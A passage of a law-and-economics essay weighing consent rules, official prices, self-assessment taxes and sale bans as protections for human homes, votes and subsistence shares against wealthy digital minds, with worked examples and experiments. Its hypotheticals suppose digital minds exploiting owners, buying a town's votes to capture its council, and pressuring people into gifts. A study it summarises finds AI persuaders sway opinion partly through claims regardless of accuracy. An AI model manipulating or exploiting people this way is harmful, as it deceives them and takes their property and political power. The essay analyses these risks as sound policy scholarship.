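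One of Smith's examples is the Wisconsin case *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997). A company moved a trailer home across land after the owners had refused all its offers. They had refused partly because they mistakenly believed the crossing might give somebody a lasting right over their land. The harm was nominal, but the court upheld punitive damages of $100,000. The property rule let the owners refuse without a good reason, whereas under a liability rule the company could have ignored their refusal at almost no cost.

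Smith also questions whether courts can rely on averages. Suppose an asset is worth $100 in three cases out of four and $40 in the fourth. Its expected value is $85, and a court that always awards $85 will be right on average. The economist Frank Knight called this risk and distinguished it from uncertainty, in which people don't know the probabilities or perhaps even the possible outcomes. Under uncertainty, the court has no reliable average to award. Land beside the first large settlement of digital minds might be hard to price because nobody would have seen such a settlement before.

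Even when a court correctly prices holdings at their average value, takers can profit without creating any value. Suppose 75 plots are worth $100,000 each to their owners, 25 are worth $40,000 each, and the court prices every plot at the average, $85,000. Each plot is worth as much to a digital mind as to its present owner. If the digital mind can tell which plots are worth more, it will take those 75 and gain $1,125,000 at their owners' expense. Smith argues that property rules leave takers less room for opportunism like this.

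The weakness of Smith's argument is that it depends on information being hard to get. He cites Kaplow and Shavell for the view that officials can easily learn the average harm and that property rules also require information that is hard to get. If the parties cannot trade, for example, lawmakers need to know who should have the land in the first place. The current popularity of property rules doesn't settle the matter for digital minds, because lawmakers developed those rules for human takers and human appraisers.

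### How strong the presumption should be

The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1997 that property rules should be the general rule. As Smith summarises his argument, the danger of underpaying owners usually outweighs the danger of holdouts.

According to Hylton, Epstein makes exceptions for holdouts and for bilateral monopoly, in which a buyer and a seller have nobody else to deal with. These could cover many of the holdings that digital minds would want most. If a digital mind needs the family's two acres because no other site is close enough to a power station, and no other buyer would pay the family $600,000, the mind and the family are in a bilateral monopoly with $1.4 million to bargain over. Low compensation is also a reason to pay more, but it does not by itself show that owners need a veto. A 50% bonus on the official price would leave none of the three owners on Ruth's street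 worse off.

Hylton's position lies between Epstein's and Kaplow and Shavell's. He bases the choice between property rules and liability rules on how well the parties can bargain, but he prefers property rules when bargaining always works.

The rule matters even in that case, as Hylton illustrates with the $75 bicycles, half of which are worth $65 to their owners and half $85. Suppose the takers value a bicycle at $100, and a lawsuit costs the public $10. Under a property rule, takers buy bicycles from both kinds of owner, and the average gain is $25. Under a liability rule, they buy from the $65 owners but take from the $85 owners, who sue. The lawsuits reduce the average gain to $20.

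This result depends on who pays for the lawsuit. If each side had to pay $5, an $85 owner would have $70 left after suing, and the taker would be $20 ahead. Any price between $70 and $80 would suit both of them better, so they would settle and avoid the waste of a lawsuit.

Hylton answers a similar objection by arguing that the threat of taking would force owners to sell cheaply and so change what they do beforehand. He imagines a house with a market price of $100,000 whose owner plants a beautiful garden. Most buyers would pay nothing extra for it, but a few would. Under a property rule, the owner can hope to get some of the extra that a garden lover would pay. Under a liability rule, the garden lover can take the house for $100,000. Owners will therefore plant fewer gardens, and takers will spend more time looking for them. Hylton judges that such losses are quite likely to be substantial,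 but he does not measure them. If they were small, his case for property rules would be much weaker in a world of easy bargaining.

Hylton's approach also explains why the law forbids some dangerous behaviour instead of pricing it. A teenager who speeds through a crowd for fun cannot negotiate with all the pedestrians, which would normally favour a liability rule. But he gains so little compared with what they might lose that a ban sacrifices nothing of value, and it sends a clearer message than damages would. The argument assumes that reckless people never gain much. If a digital mind gained more from a dangerous activity than its victims could lose, his reasoning would favour damages, as long as the mind could pay them.

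### Whether the right already contains the remedy

All these arguments treat the remedy as something lawmakers can choose after they have decided who owns what. Schwartz and Markovits, in *Who Owns What?*, think Calabresi and Melamed were wrong to ask which remedy costs least before asking what the entitlement contains. They argue that once we know what it contains, choosing a remedy is often a matter of interpretation rather than policy.

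This is close to Rose's point that a homeowner has a smaller entitlement when someone else holds an option to buy the home. A contract might grant less than ownership to begin with. If a seller fails to deliver a hundred standard servers, enough money to buy the same servers elsewhere may give the customer everything the contract promised. Schwartz and Markovits hold that contract entitlements, properly understood, commonly imply liability-rule protection.

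They argue that strong rights often encourage investment but weak rights often make exchange more efficient, and conclude that states are wrong to always use property rules to protect property. On their view, the prevalence of property rules that Smith set out to explain is partly a mistake.

Their approach is less useful where nobody has settled what an entitlement includes. Existing law fairly clearly lets a homeowner refuse a private buyer. It is less clear whether she could object to a thousand digital minds that ran silently next door but warmed her garden by two degrees. A legislature would have to decide, and an obvious consideration would be the cost of each possible rule, which brings back the question Calabresi and Melamed asked.

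### Which holdings are like possessions

Homes and land are the clearest examples of human possessions that should be taken only with the owner's consent. A digital mind that wants a house knows which house it wants and who owns it. Other claimants can follow the first, and a court may badly misjudge what the house is worth to its owner.

The human body belongs under a property rule, which requires consent, when somebody deliberately wants to use or injure it. Calabresi and Melamed would not let officials weigh a rape victim's loss against the rapist's benefit, even if efficiency were the only aim. Damages are more suitable for the small risks that thousands of machines impose on the body, because their operators cannot ask everybody's permission. They are also more suitable for widespread noise, the warming of rivers and accidental blackouts.

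Savings in shares need the protection of consent too, even though shares have a market price and their owners are seldom attached to them, because an official price is always slightly out of date. Suppose a share closes at $100 and is worth $103 the next morning. If a digital mind could take a million shares at the previous day's price, it would gain $3 million at the shareholders' expense. A fast enough claimant could profit in the same way from a price that was one second old.

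Better forecasting would move some harms from the category the law prices to the category that requires consent. If a digital mind can predict a day in advance that its demand for power will black out a street of forty houses, it knows whom it will harm, unlike a driver who cannot know whom he will hit. It could pay the forty households for their consent or use less power. If the blackout will affect 40,000 houses, even a perfect forecast would not make it practical to ask everyone.

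### If digital minds are better appraisers

A digital mind that could tell what a home was worth to its owner would have an advantage under either rule. Under a liability rule, it would know that Ruth could lose $60,000, so it could demand $59,000 to stay away even if it would have accepted $30,000. Under a property rule, it would know that the family would sell for no less than $600,000, so it could offer $601,000 and refuse to go higher. The family could still say no, but if they sold, they would get almost none of the surplus.

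Now suppose a digital appraiser can tell the court what a house is worth to its current holder, and the court sets the price at that figure. Ruth's house would cost $180,000, so claimants that value it at $150,000 would not take it, however often they copied themselves. A claimant that values it at $1 million would take it, but anyone who wanted to take it from that claimant would have to pay $1 million. This would end wasteful takings, repeated takings and underpayment, and so remove most of the efficiency case for requiring consent. Owners would still have less reason to invest, because Hylton's gardener would be paid what her garden was worth to her but would get no share of the extra value the garden lover placed on it.

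The appraiser would also have to be honest, since a court that could not value the house itself might be unable to check the figure. If the appraiser understated Ruth's $180,000 valuation by 10%, the official price would be $162,000. A claimant that valued the house at $170,000 would then take it, destroying $10,000 of value.

But an honest appraiser would also make voluntary sales easier. Calabresi and Melamed note the irony that officials set prices best when information is perfect and free, since private bargaining would also work then if it cost nothing. Owners could not bluff about their reservation prices if everybody could see the appraisals. The parties might still fail to agree, because people who know each other's reservation prices may disagree about how to divide the surplus, as Hylton points out. If Ruth and the $1 million claimant did agree, the claimant would get the house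 under either rule. Ruth would receive $180,000 if the claimant could take the house without her consent, or $590,000 if the claimant needed her consent and they split the surplus equally.

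## Mixed rules: divided entitlements, self-assessed prices and compulsory licences

Without an honest appraiser, a court has to rely largely on what owners say their homes are worth to them, and owners who expect to be paid have a reason to exaggerate. Several legal scholars have proposed rules that discourage exaggeration by giving the owner and the claimant each some control over the holding.

### Splitting an entitlement

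Ayres and Talley argue in *Solomonic Bargaining* that a liability rule, which lawyers usually think of as a substitute for bargaining, can help people bargain. Under a property rule, everybody knows the owner is the seller, so she overstates what the thing is worth to her, the buyer understates what it is worth to him, and a sale that would benefit both may never happen.

A liability rule divides the entitlement, because the owner keeps the thing while the claimant holds an option to take it at an official price. The owner can then pay the claimant not to take it, or sell it for less than that price if the claimant would not otherwise take it.

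The deal an owner proposes shows whether she values the holding above or below the official price, which leaves her less room to exaggerate to the claimant. Suppose the official price is $50. If the holding is worth $40 to her, she will not pay to prevent a taking that would bring her $50. If it is worth $65 to her, she will not offer to sell it for less than $50. This works best if the price is fixed and both sides know it. When courts try to match damages to each owner's loss, the owner knows more than the claimant about what a taking would cost, and Ayres and Talley find that this can undermine bargaining.

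They expect a similar benefit when two people own parts of the same thing. If Smith offers too little for Jones's share, Jones can offer to buy Smith's share at the same low valuation. But Jones needs money to make that threat. Suppose the family and a digital mind each owned half of the two acres, and the digital mind offered $300,000 for the family's half. If the family could raise only $250,000, it could not buy the digital mind's half at that price.

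### Thirteen cents

In Ayres and Talley's numerical example, the owner's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the claimant's is either $40 or $60. Each knows only their own valuation. The owner says which kind of deal she wants, and the claimant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the thing always went to whoever valued it more, its final holder would value it at $63 on average.

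Under a property rule, an offer of $20 has a 20% chance of success, an offer of $30 has a 30% chance, and so on. A claimant maximizes his expected profit by offering half his own valuation, so the $40 claimant offers $20 and the $60 claimant offers $30.

Under a liability rule with an official price of $50, a claimant who values the thing at $60 would take it if no deal were made, and one who values it at $40 would not. Each gains by being mistaken for the other, so both make the same offers: they will pay $32.50 for the thing, or accept $17.50 to leave it alone. An owner who values it at $15 is indifferent between selling and refusing, because refusing gives her an even chance of receiving $50 or keeping the thing, an average of $32.50. Owners who value it below $15 sell, those who value it above $85 pay the claimant to leave it alone, and the rest make no deal.

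| | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The parties make a deal | 25% | 30% |
| The claimant takes without a deal | 0% | 35% |
| The owner keeps the thing without a deal | 75% | 35% |
| Average outcome for the owner | $53.25 | $51.13 |
| Average outcome for the claimant | $6.50 | $8.75 |
| Total | $59.75 | $59.88 |

The liability rule produces more deals and raises the total by about 13 cents, but leaves owners $2.12 worse off on average. Ayres and Talley note that the total can rise by as much as $3 if claimants value the thing at $20 or $80 instead of $40 or $60.

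The advantage disappears if claimants are much richer. If every claimant values the thing at $1,000, the best offer under a property rule is $100, because a lower one would save a few dollars but risk losing a gain of at least $900. Every owner accepts, so no worthwhile sale fails, and owners gain $50 on average. Under a liability rule, the claimant pays $50 and owners gain nothing on average. The same is true of any claimant who values the thing at $200 or more. This result depends on claimants making the offers. If owners made them, they might ask for too much, because they would not know how much a claimant could pay.

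### Whether bargaining deserves the credit

Kaplow and Shavell (1995), in *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?*, agree that liability rules may do better when bargaining is imperfect, but they attribute this to the liability rule's better results when bargaining fails. They reason that the liability rule does better without bargaining and the two rules do equally well with perfect bargaining, so bargaining must add more under the property rule.

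In Kaplow and Shavell's illustration, welfare without bargaining is $90 under a liability rule and $70 under a property rule, and perfect bargaining would raise both to $100. If half of all worthwhile deals succeed, bargaining adds $5 under the liability rule and $15 under the property rule. The liability rule still yields more welfare, $95 against $85, but only because it started $20 higher. They admit that their general claim about imperfect bargaining is a guess.

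Ayres and Talley's own example fits this. Without bargaining, the thing would be worth $50 on average under the property rule and $55 under the liability rule. Bargaining adds $9.75 under the property rule but only $4.88 under the liability rule, even though the liability rule leads to more deals.

In their reply, *Distinguishing between consensual and nonconsensual advantages of liability rules*, Ayres and Talley concede that their earlier example did not separate the benefits of bargaining from the benefits of taking. They offer another example meant to do so, and describe their result as a "possibility theorem". They wanted to refute the view, which they associate with the judge Richard Posner, that property rules are always more efficient when transaction costs are low. A single counterexample is enough to refute that view, but it does not show how often liability rules would help. *Optional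 Law in Property* defends the older view, at least for property law, arguing that property rules make better use of private information when transaction costs are low.

### Cards and tokens

Croson and Johnston (2000), in *Experimental Results on Bargaining Under Alternative Property Rights Regimes*, tested how students bargain under different rules. One student, the taker, had a card worth $8 that both players could see. The other, the holder, secretly drew a card worth $4, $6 or $10. The taker could offer to buy the holder's card or capture it. If the holder refused an offer, all payoffs were halved, and the taker could then capture the card or give up and receive 50 cents.

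A taker who captured the card earned nothing under the property rule. Under the liability rule, the taker earned $8 but had to pay $6.67, the average value of the holder's cards. In another version, ownership was uncertain. A taker who captured a $4 card always won, but if the card was worth $6 or $10, a roll of dice that strongly favoured the holder decided who won.

| | Property rule | Liability rule | Uncertain ownership |
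|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34 | 36 | 144 |
| Takers who began with an offer | 90% | 99% | 59% |
| Average offer | $3.80 | $3.96 | $3.54 |
| Offers that holders accepted | 81% | 88% | 56% |
| Games that ended in a sale | 73% | 87% | 33% |

The results give Ayres and Talley some support, because a liability rule did not stop people from bargaining. The difference between 81% and 88% narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Uncertain ownership did much worse, although Ayres and Talley had suggested that it could also encourage honest bargaining. In a fourth version, with 30 students, the higher card always won after a capture, and takers captured immediately in 83% of games. Croson and Johnston conclude that knowing in advance who owns a thing may matter more than the remedy for taking it.

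Even under the property rule, the experiment didn't give holders a true veto, because a holder who refused to sell a $10 card ended up with only $5. This resembles a dispute in which a digital mind can tie up a family's land in court for years, not one in which the family can refuse and carry on as before. More sales were also not always better. Under the liability rule, the theory predicted that even holders of $10 cards would sell to takers for whom the card was worth only $8.

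In a later experiment, reported in *How to Protect Entitlements* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2017), the owner clearly valued the thing more. The experiment paired 190 students in Hamburg. One student in each pair earned a token by counting the ones in tables of ones and zeros. The token was worth 48 to its owner and 24 to the other student, who could take it, and both knew these figures. The owner could pay the other student not to take it. Under the property rule, the owner always got the token back. Under the liability rules, a student who took it had to pay fixed damages between 0 and 30.

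Standard theory predicts that the owner will keep the token under every rule. In the liability-rule cases, the students made a deal only 38% of the time. Owners still kept the token in 77% of cases, mainly because most of the students who were free to take it chose not to. If they had all taken it, owners would have kept it only 38% of the time. Some would have lost money by taking it, because the damages were sometimes higher than 24, but scruples probably restrained others. Human owners could not count on a digital mind to have similar scruples.

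Bar-Gill and Engel trace many of the failed deals to conflicting ideas of fairness. As damages rose, many owners offered less because they had less to lose. Many takers demanded more, perhaps because taking the token seemed more acceptable when the owner would be well compensated. Lower damages could therefore make a deal more likely, but they also left the owner worse off if no deal was reached and the taker took the token.

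### Who should choose

Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, question the standard advice to use liability rules when bargaining is difficult. (James Krier is not the Séb Krier who proposed the bargaining club.) They argue that whatever prevents people from bargaining often prevents a court from setting a good price. Having many owners means more people for a buyer to negotiate with and more losses for a court to assess. Two parties may fail to agree because each hides what the thing is worth to them, but they can hide it from a judge too.

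They add that courts may discourage people from learning to bargain. Suppose a landowner with a right of way across her neighbour's field buys another plot behind her own and needs to extend the path to it. She could negotiate with the neighbour before buying the plot, but she has little reason to if a court will let her extend the path and pay damages. A digital mind that wants all 1,000 parcels of Guidacres could likewise buy 999 and ask a court to price the last one. If it expected no help from the court, it would do better to get every owner to sign a contract that takes effect only if all the others sign.

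Where a court does set a price, Krier and Schwab propose giving the option to the "best chooser", the party that can most easily compare its own costs with an official estimate of the other side's costs. They developed this principle to repair rule four, under which residents can stop a polluter by paying its officially estimated losses, but a large group of residents may fail to agree on whether to pay. If the polluter is the best chooser, it can keep the right to pollute or choose to stop and collect the court's estimate of the residents' harm.

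Suppose that a digital mind's cooling system does $360,000 of harm to its neighbours, and silencing it would cost $200,000. If the mind has to pay damages for the noise, it will silence the system to avoid paying $360,000. If it can instead collect $360,000 for stopping, it will also silence the system, and make a profit of $160,000. Both rules are equally efficient, but under the second the neighbours pay, so the party best placed to decide whether the noise continues should not necessarily be the one who gets the money.

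The same principle could give human homeowners the option. Suppose a digital mind values each house on Ruth's street at $150,000 and a court knows this. Each owner may stay or require the digital mind to buy their house for $150,000. Pat and Quinn sell, gaining $70,000 and $50,000, and Ruth stays because her house is worth $180,000 to her. Each house ends up with whoever values it more, the court does not need to find out what any house is worth to its owner, and nobody has to move against their will.

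In finance, this is called a put option, which lets its holder sell at a fixed price. The risk of an incorrect price now falls mainly on the digital mind. If each house were worth only $90,000 to the digital mind, Quinn would still sell for $150,000, and the digital mind would lose $60,000. A house worth $100,000 to Quinn would also pass to a mind that values it less. If the price always equalled the digital mind's full valuation, the mind would also have no reason to look for good sites. A court could set a lower price and apply the rule only to digital minds that had applied to build in the area.

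*Optional Law in Property* argues that put options are less efficient than call options for property, because call options make better use of private information. If claimants' valuations are the main unknown, this is a good reason to let claimants choose whether to buy. The reason is weaker if nearly every digital mind values a house more than most owners do, because the main unknown is then which owners would rather stay, and the owners know this best.

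### Naming your own price

Instead of asking a court to set the price, the law could ask the owner to name it. Ayres and Talley credit Saul Levmore with the idea that owners will be more honest about what their property is worth if they do not know whether the figure will be used as an offer to sell. A system of self-assessment could work like this:

1. Ruth publicly names a price for her house.
2. She pays an annual tax of 5% of that price.
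3. Anyone who pays the price can take the house, and she cannot refuse.

Ruth pays more tax if she names a high price, but if she names a low one, somebody may buy the house for less than it is worth to her. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, in *Radical Markets* (2018), proposed a system like this for most private property, with the revenue going back to the public. Lee Anne Fennell, in *Revealing Options* (2005), explored a wider range of arrangements in which owners set the price of an option that others can exercise against them.

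An owner has a reason to be honest only if the tax rate is close to the yearly chance of a sale. Suppose Ruth names $180,000, exactly what her house is worth to her. At a 5% tax rate, adding $1,000 to the price would cost her $50 a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody will buy the house, the increase would also bring her $50 a year on average, so she has nothing to gain by changing her price. If a sale were more likely, she would do better to name a higher price, and if less likely, a lower one.

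If she declares the honest price, she pays $9,000 a year in tax. At a 5% interest rate, that is about what a year of living in a $180,000 house is worth. Unless she gets some of the revenue back, she is in effect paying rent on her own home.

Now suppose a digital mind values the house at $10 million.

| Price Ruth names | Annual tax | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | $9,000 | The digital mind takes the house and gains $9.82 million |
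| $9.9 million | $495,000 | The digital mind takes the house and gains $100,000 |
| $10.1 million | $505,000 | Ruth stays for as long as she can pay the tax |

The middle row would make Ruth very rich, so self-assessment can be much better for human owners than a court's price of $120,000. But Ruth would have to know roughly what the digital mind would pay, and she might have to pay the tax before the sale. If she could afford only $12,000 a year in tax, she could not name a price above $240,000, so her price would reflect how much tax she could pay rather than how much she valued her home. Letting her pay the tax after the sale would help if she wanted to sell, but if she wanted to stay, she would have to pay more than $500,000 every year.

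The digital mind could keep the house much more easily than Ruth could. Suppose that no human can pay more than $300,000 for it and no other digital mind wants it. The digital mind can name a price of $301,000, pay about $15,000 a year in tax and be safe from a forced sale, even though the house is worth $10 million to it. Ruth would have to pay more than thirty times as much tax for the same security. The threat of a forced sale gives owners little reason to declare what a property is worth to them when nobody else can pay close to that amount.

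Competition between digital minds would change this. If a second one would pay $9 million, the first would have to name a price at least that high and pay at least $450,000 a year in tax. If $450,000 from this one house were divided equally among Pat, Quinn and Ruth, each would get $150,000 a year. But if a million digital minds also had equal shares in the revenue, each person would get less than 50 cents a year.

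A legislature could exempt people's main homes from forced sale and apply self-assessment to other property, such as commercial land. Those homes would then keep the protection of a property rule.

### AI companies and human books

Lawmakers already have to choose between giving authors a veto and setting an official price when AI companies want to train their systems on human works. The claimants here are companies rather than digital minds, and they can outbid authors whether or not their systems have any welfare.

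American copyright law has used official prices. Ayres and Talley give the example of compulsory licences, which have let people record songs, play them on jukeboxes or retransmit certain television programmes for a set royalty. Patent owners had stronger protection until the Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The appeals court had generally granted an injunction to a patent owner who won an infringement case, except in unusual cases. The Supreme Court rejected this rule and required the owner to show irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favoured an injunction and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. An owner who fails this test may have to accept payment while the infringer continues to use the invention, so judges can choose between a property rule and a liability rule in each case.

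Suppose an AI company would gain $300 from training on each of three novels. Their authors would need at least $50, $200 and $5,000 respectively to agree, and negotiating with each would cost $400.

| Rule | $50 author | $200 author | $5,000 author | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, with separate negotiations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opt-out that no author hears about | −$50 | −$200 | −$5,000 | +$900 | −$4,350 |
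| Compulsory licence at $150 | +$100 | −$50 | −$4,850 | +$450 | −$4,350 |
| Licence at $150 that authors may refuse | +$100 | 0 | 0 | +$150 | +$250 |

An opt-out has the same result as a veto if every author hears about it and can use it easily, and the same result as free use if no author does. The compulsory licence does badly here because one author objects strongly. If that author needed only $100, the compulsory licence would produce a total gain of $550, compared with $450 for a licence that authors could refuse.

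Existing laws and proposals differ in which of these options they use. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out.

In the United States, three writers sued the AI company Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment. He also ruled that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

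The settlement resolved claims about past conduct and did not license future training, though it is sometimes described as a price for training data. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that had bought a book lawfully could train on it without paying the author anything more. The threat of much larger damages helps explain the $3,000. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $75 billion for 500,000 works.

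India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025 that would let AI developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully. A government-appointed body would set the royalty rates, and a central organisation would collect the money from developers and distribute it to creators. Creators who never hear about an opt-out could be paid, but those who strongly object would lose their veto.

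These disputes show that lawmakers may consider replacing consent with an official price because there are so many owners, even when some of them object. The disputes are a weaker guide to how the law should treat homes and land. An author still has her book after a company trains on it and can keep selling copies, although the company's system may compete with her. If a digital mind takes a family's house at an official price, the family has to move.

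## Inalienability rules: holdings that may not be sold

Under every rule discussed so far, a digital mind that pays enough can acquire the family's house. An inalienability rule prevents this, and such rules are already common. Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, note that people cannot sell their organs, most of their constitutional rights or their claims to social benefits.

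Calabresi and Melamed give five grounds for banning a sale between a willing seller and a willing buyer: harm to third parties, offence that nobody can price, people's wish to bind themselves, paternalism and distribution.

### A hundred households

"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives an example of harm to third parties in which Taney wants to sell his land to Chase, a polluter, which would lower the value of Marshall's land. Marshall could pay Taney not to sell, but if many landowners were in Marshall's position, freeloaders would probably prevent them from doing the same.

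Sellers can also harm one another. Suppose that 100 households each value their holding at 100, and digital minds offer 150 for each. Each sale leaves every other household worse off by 1, because a village with fewer families finds it harder to keep its school and clinic open. A household gains 50 by selling, whatever its neighbours do. But if they all sell, each receives 150, loses 99 through the other sales and ends with 51, whereas each would have had 100 if nobody had sold. A household that refused while the other 99 sold would have only 1.

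A property rule doesn't solve this, because it lets each household veto only its own sale, not its neighbours' sales. A ban on sales would keep every household at 100, and so would a charge of 99 on each sale, shared among the other 99 households. A household that sold for 150 would have only 51 left after the charge, so no household would sell.

The charge is much better than the ban if digital minds value each holding at 1,000. A buyer could pay the household 150 and the charge of 99 and still gain 751. If every household sold, each would receive 150 from its buyer, lose 99 through its neighbours' sales and get 99 back from the charges, so it would end with 150. Under a ban, each household would end with 100, and a surplus of 801 on every holding would be lost.

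Calabresi and Melamed suggest a similar tax on sales of land to polluters. They would ban the sales instead if the harm were so great that nobody was likely to pay the tax, since calculating it would be wasted effort. This reason for a ban weakens as buyers get richer, because a very rich digital mind might pay almost any tax.

The households could also agree to sell only as a group. They would then refuse anything below 199 each, the price at which selling leaves them as well off as staying. If the digital minds would pay 1,000, the households could bargain for a share of the 801 difference, which might bring them far more than the charge would. But requiring every member's agreement would invite holdouts, and deciding by majority vote could force out somebody like Ruth, who values her house more than her neighbours value theirs.

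If the harm came all at once, a limit on the number of sales might work better than a charge or a ban. Suppose the school closes when fewer than 40 households remain, and the sales do no other harm. The first 60 sales then harm nobody. If digital minds value each holding at only 150, a charge of 99 would stop all 60 sales, although each would create a surplus of 50. A cap of 60 would allow these sales and prevent any more.

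### Harms that a charge cannot cover

To charge for a harm, somebody has to put a figure on it. Calabresi and Melamed use the word "moralisms" for harms that no official can measure in a way that people would accept. In their example, Marshall may be unhappy because other people are slaves or paupers, or because they die after selling a kidney. The state can't charge for this harm, so it has to ignore it or forbid the sale.

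Suppose a digital mind offers a man $10 million to control his body for a year through an implant. Many people might find this degrading, as they would slavery, and a legislature could reasonably ban it without deciding whether the average citizen's distress is worth $5 or $5,000. A destitute person who has sold his last right to food or heating might cause similar distress, but he would also impose a cost that officials can measure, because other people will probably have to support him.

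Moralisms could justify forbidding almost anything. Some people would be distressed to see a digital mind own any house on their street, and people have felt the same about neighbours of another race or religion. Calabresi and Melamed say only that a society will not always give a moralism enough weight to prohibit the sale, which leaves open how a society should decide when to prohibit one.

The case for banning the sale of votes is stronger, and it doesn't depend on anybody's feelings. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters. Control of the council would be worth $10 million to a digital mind, and its policies would cost each resident $5,000, or $5 million in total. A resident who thinks her vote has a 1% chance of deciding the election would value it at $50. The digital mind could buy 501 votes at $60 each for about $30,000.

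Even an accurate charge fails if the buyer gets control of the body that collects it. A charge of $5 million would cover the residents' losses, and the digital mind would still gain almost $5 million. But the council sets the charge, and whoever holds 501 votes controls the council, so the digital mind could pay the $5 million and then vote itself a refund.

### Owners who want their hands tied

Some people want a rule that stops them from making a sale they would regret. Calabresi and Melamed call this "self paternalism" and compare it to Ulysses tying himself to the mast. Self paternalism is consistent with the idea that individuals are the best judges of their own good, because they choose the restriction themselves. True paternalism, such as restrictions on what minors may do, assumes that other people know better than the person being restricted what is good for that person.

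People might want to bind themselves not to sell a subsistence share. Suppose everybody is entitled to 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $1,000 at 10 cents each, and a digital mind offers one person $20,000 for their permanent right. At a 5% interest rate, this is a fair price if the price of electricity never changes. But if electricity becomes ten times as expensive, the person's former share will cost $10,000 a year, and the $20,000 will still earn only $1,000 a year, enough to buy a tenth of it. A digital mind that could forecast the increase would have a good reason to make the offer before it happened.

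A narrower ban could prevent this without stopping all trade. People could sell the electricity they don't use each year, but not the right to future years' electricity. Somebody who used 6,000 of their 10,000 kilowatt-hours could sell the other 4,000 for $400 at this year's price, or $4,000 if the price rose tenfold.

People can bind themselves without a rule that binds everybody. They could register their share as unsaleable for ten years, and those who wanted to sell could stay off the register. The same might work for a kidney, since somebody who expects to fall into debt could give up the right to sell one beforehand. It would not work for votes, because people who never sold theirs would still suffer if their neighbours did.

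Paternalism is an awkward justification for protecting humans from digital minds. If the wiser party should decide, and a digital mind understood a person's interests better than any human official did, then the digital mind should decide for her. It might advise her to keep her house, but it might also have a conflict of interest because it wants to buy the house itself.

### Who gains from a ban

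A ban on sales also redistributes wealth. Calabresi and Melamed observe that forbidding the sale of babies shifts wealth from people who can easily have them to people who get an unwanted baby for free. A ban on selling kidneys similarly helps a patient who receives a donated kidney, at the expense of someone who would have sold one.

If the law forbade selling homes to digital minds, the family on the two acres might get $400,000 from a human buyer instead of up to $2 million from a digital one. Young couples looking for a house would gain, because they would no longer have to bid against digital minds. The ban would therefore favour humans who don't yet own homes over those who do. A ban on selling subsistence shares would do less to favour some humans over others if everybody started with the same share and nobody could buy more.

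Calabresi and Melamed warn that lawmakers may disguise a redistribution by justifying it on other grounds. In their example, a town zones land as open space, supposedly to make the poor happier, but the zoning also raises the price of suburban housing. Human landlords could likewise cite human dignity in a campaign against ownership by digital minds when they mainly want to keep rival landlords out.

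### Sales, gifts and rules about who may own

In *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985), Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that inalienability is too broad a category. A law can restrict who may hold something, what the holder must do with it, and how she may transfer it. It can also treat sales and gifts differently:

| | Gifts allowed | Gifts forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sales allowed | A house | The assets of someone about to go bankrupt, who might give them to relatives to keep them from creditors |
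| Sales forbidden | A kidney | A vote |

Besides efficiency and distribution, Rose-Ackerman recognised another reason for restrictions, that some markets are incompatible with a responsible democratic state. The sale of 501 votes is an example.

Her other two kinds of restriction could protect homes with less interference than a complete ban on sales. If the law required a human to live in the family's house, a digital mind could buy the house and rent it out but could not replace it with machines, so it would have no reason to offer $2 million. If the law allowed only humans to own the house, the family could still sell it to other people. A rule of this kind could also let people trade parts of the 0.01% share that Shulman and Bostrom would reserve for humans, while preventing digital minds from acquiring any of it.

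Allowing gifts but not sales is risky if the recipient is very persuasive. The usual reason for letting people give away a kidney but not sell it is that a gift shows they are not acting out of financial need, but it doesn't show that they have resisted pressure or flattery. A persuasive enough digital mind could therefore get people to give it things it isn't allowed to buy.

### A more persuasive buyer

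AI systems can already persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of persuader they had, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

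| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control group | Additional shift when AI did the persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their effect on opinion rose by 1.0 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

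The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could barely tell which persuaders made things up.

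In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically ten months after the conversation. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

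Nobody in these experiments sold anything valuable, and people probably defend their homes more stubbornly than their opinions on a policy or a £1 bonus they have just received. On the other hand, these AI systems from 2025 and 2026 met strangers for a few minutes and had nothing to gain, whereas a future digital mind might know the owner well and want the home badly.

### When a cooling-off period is enough

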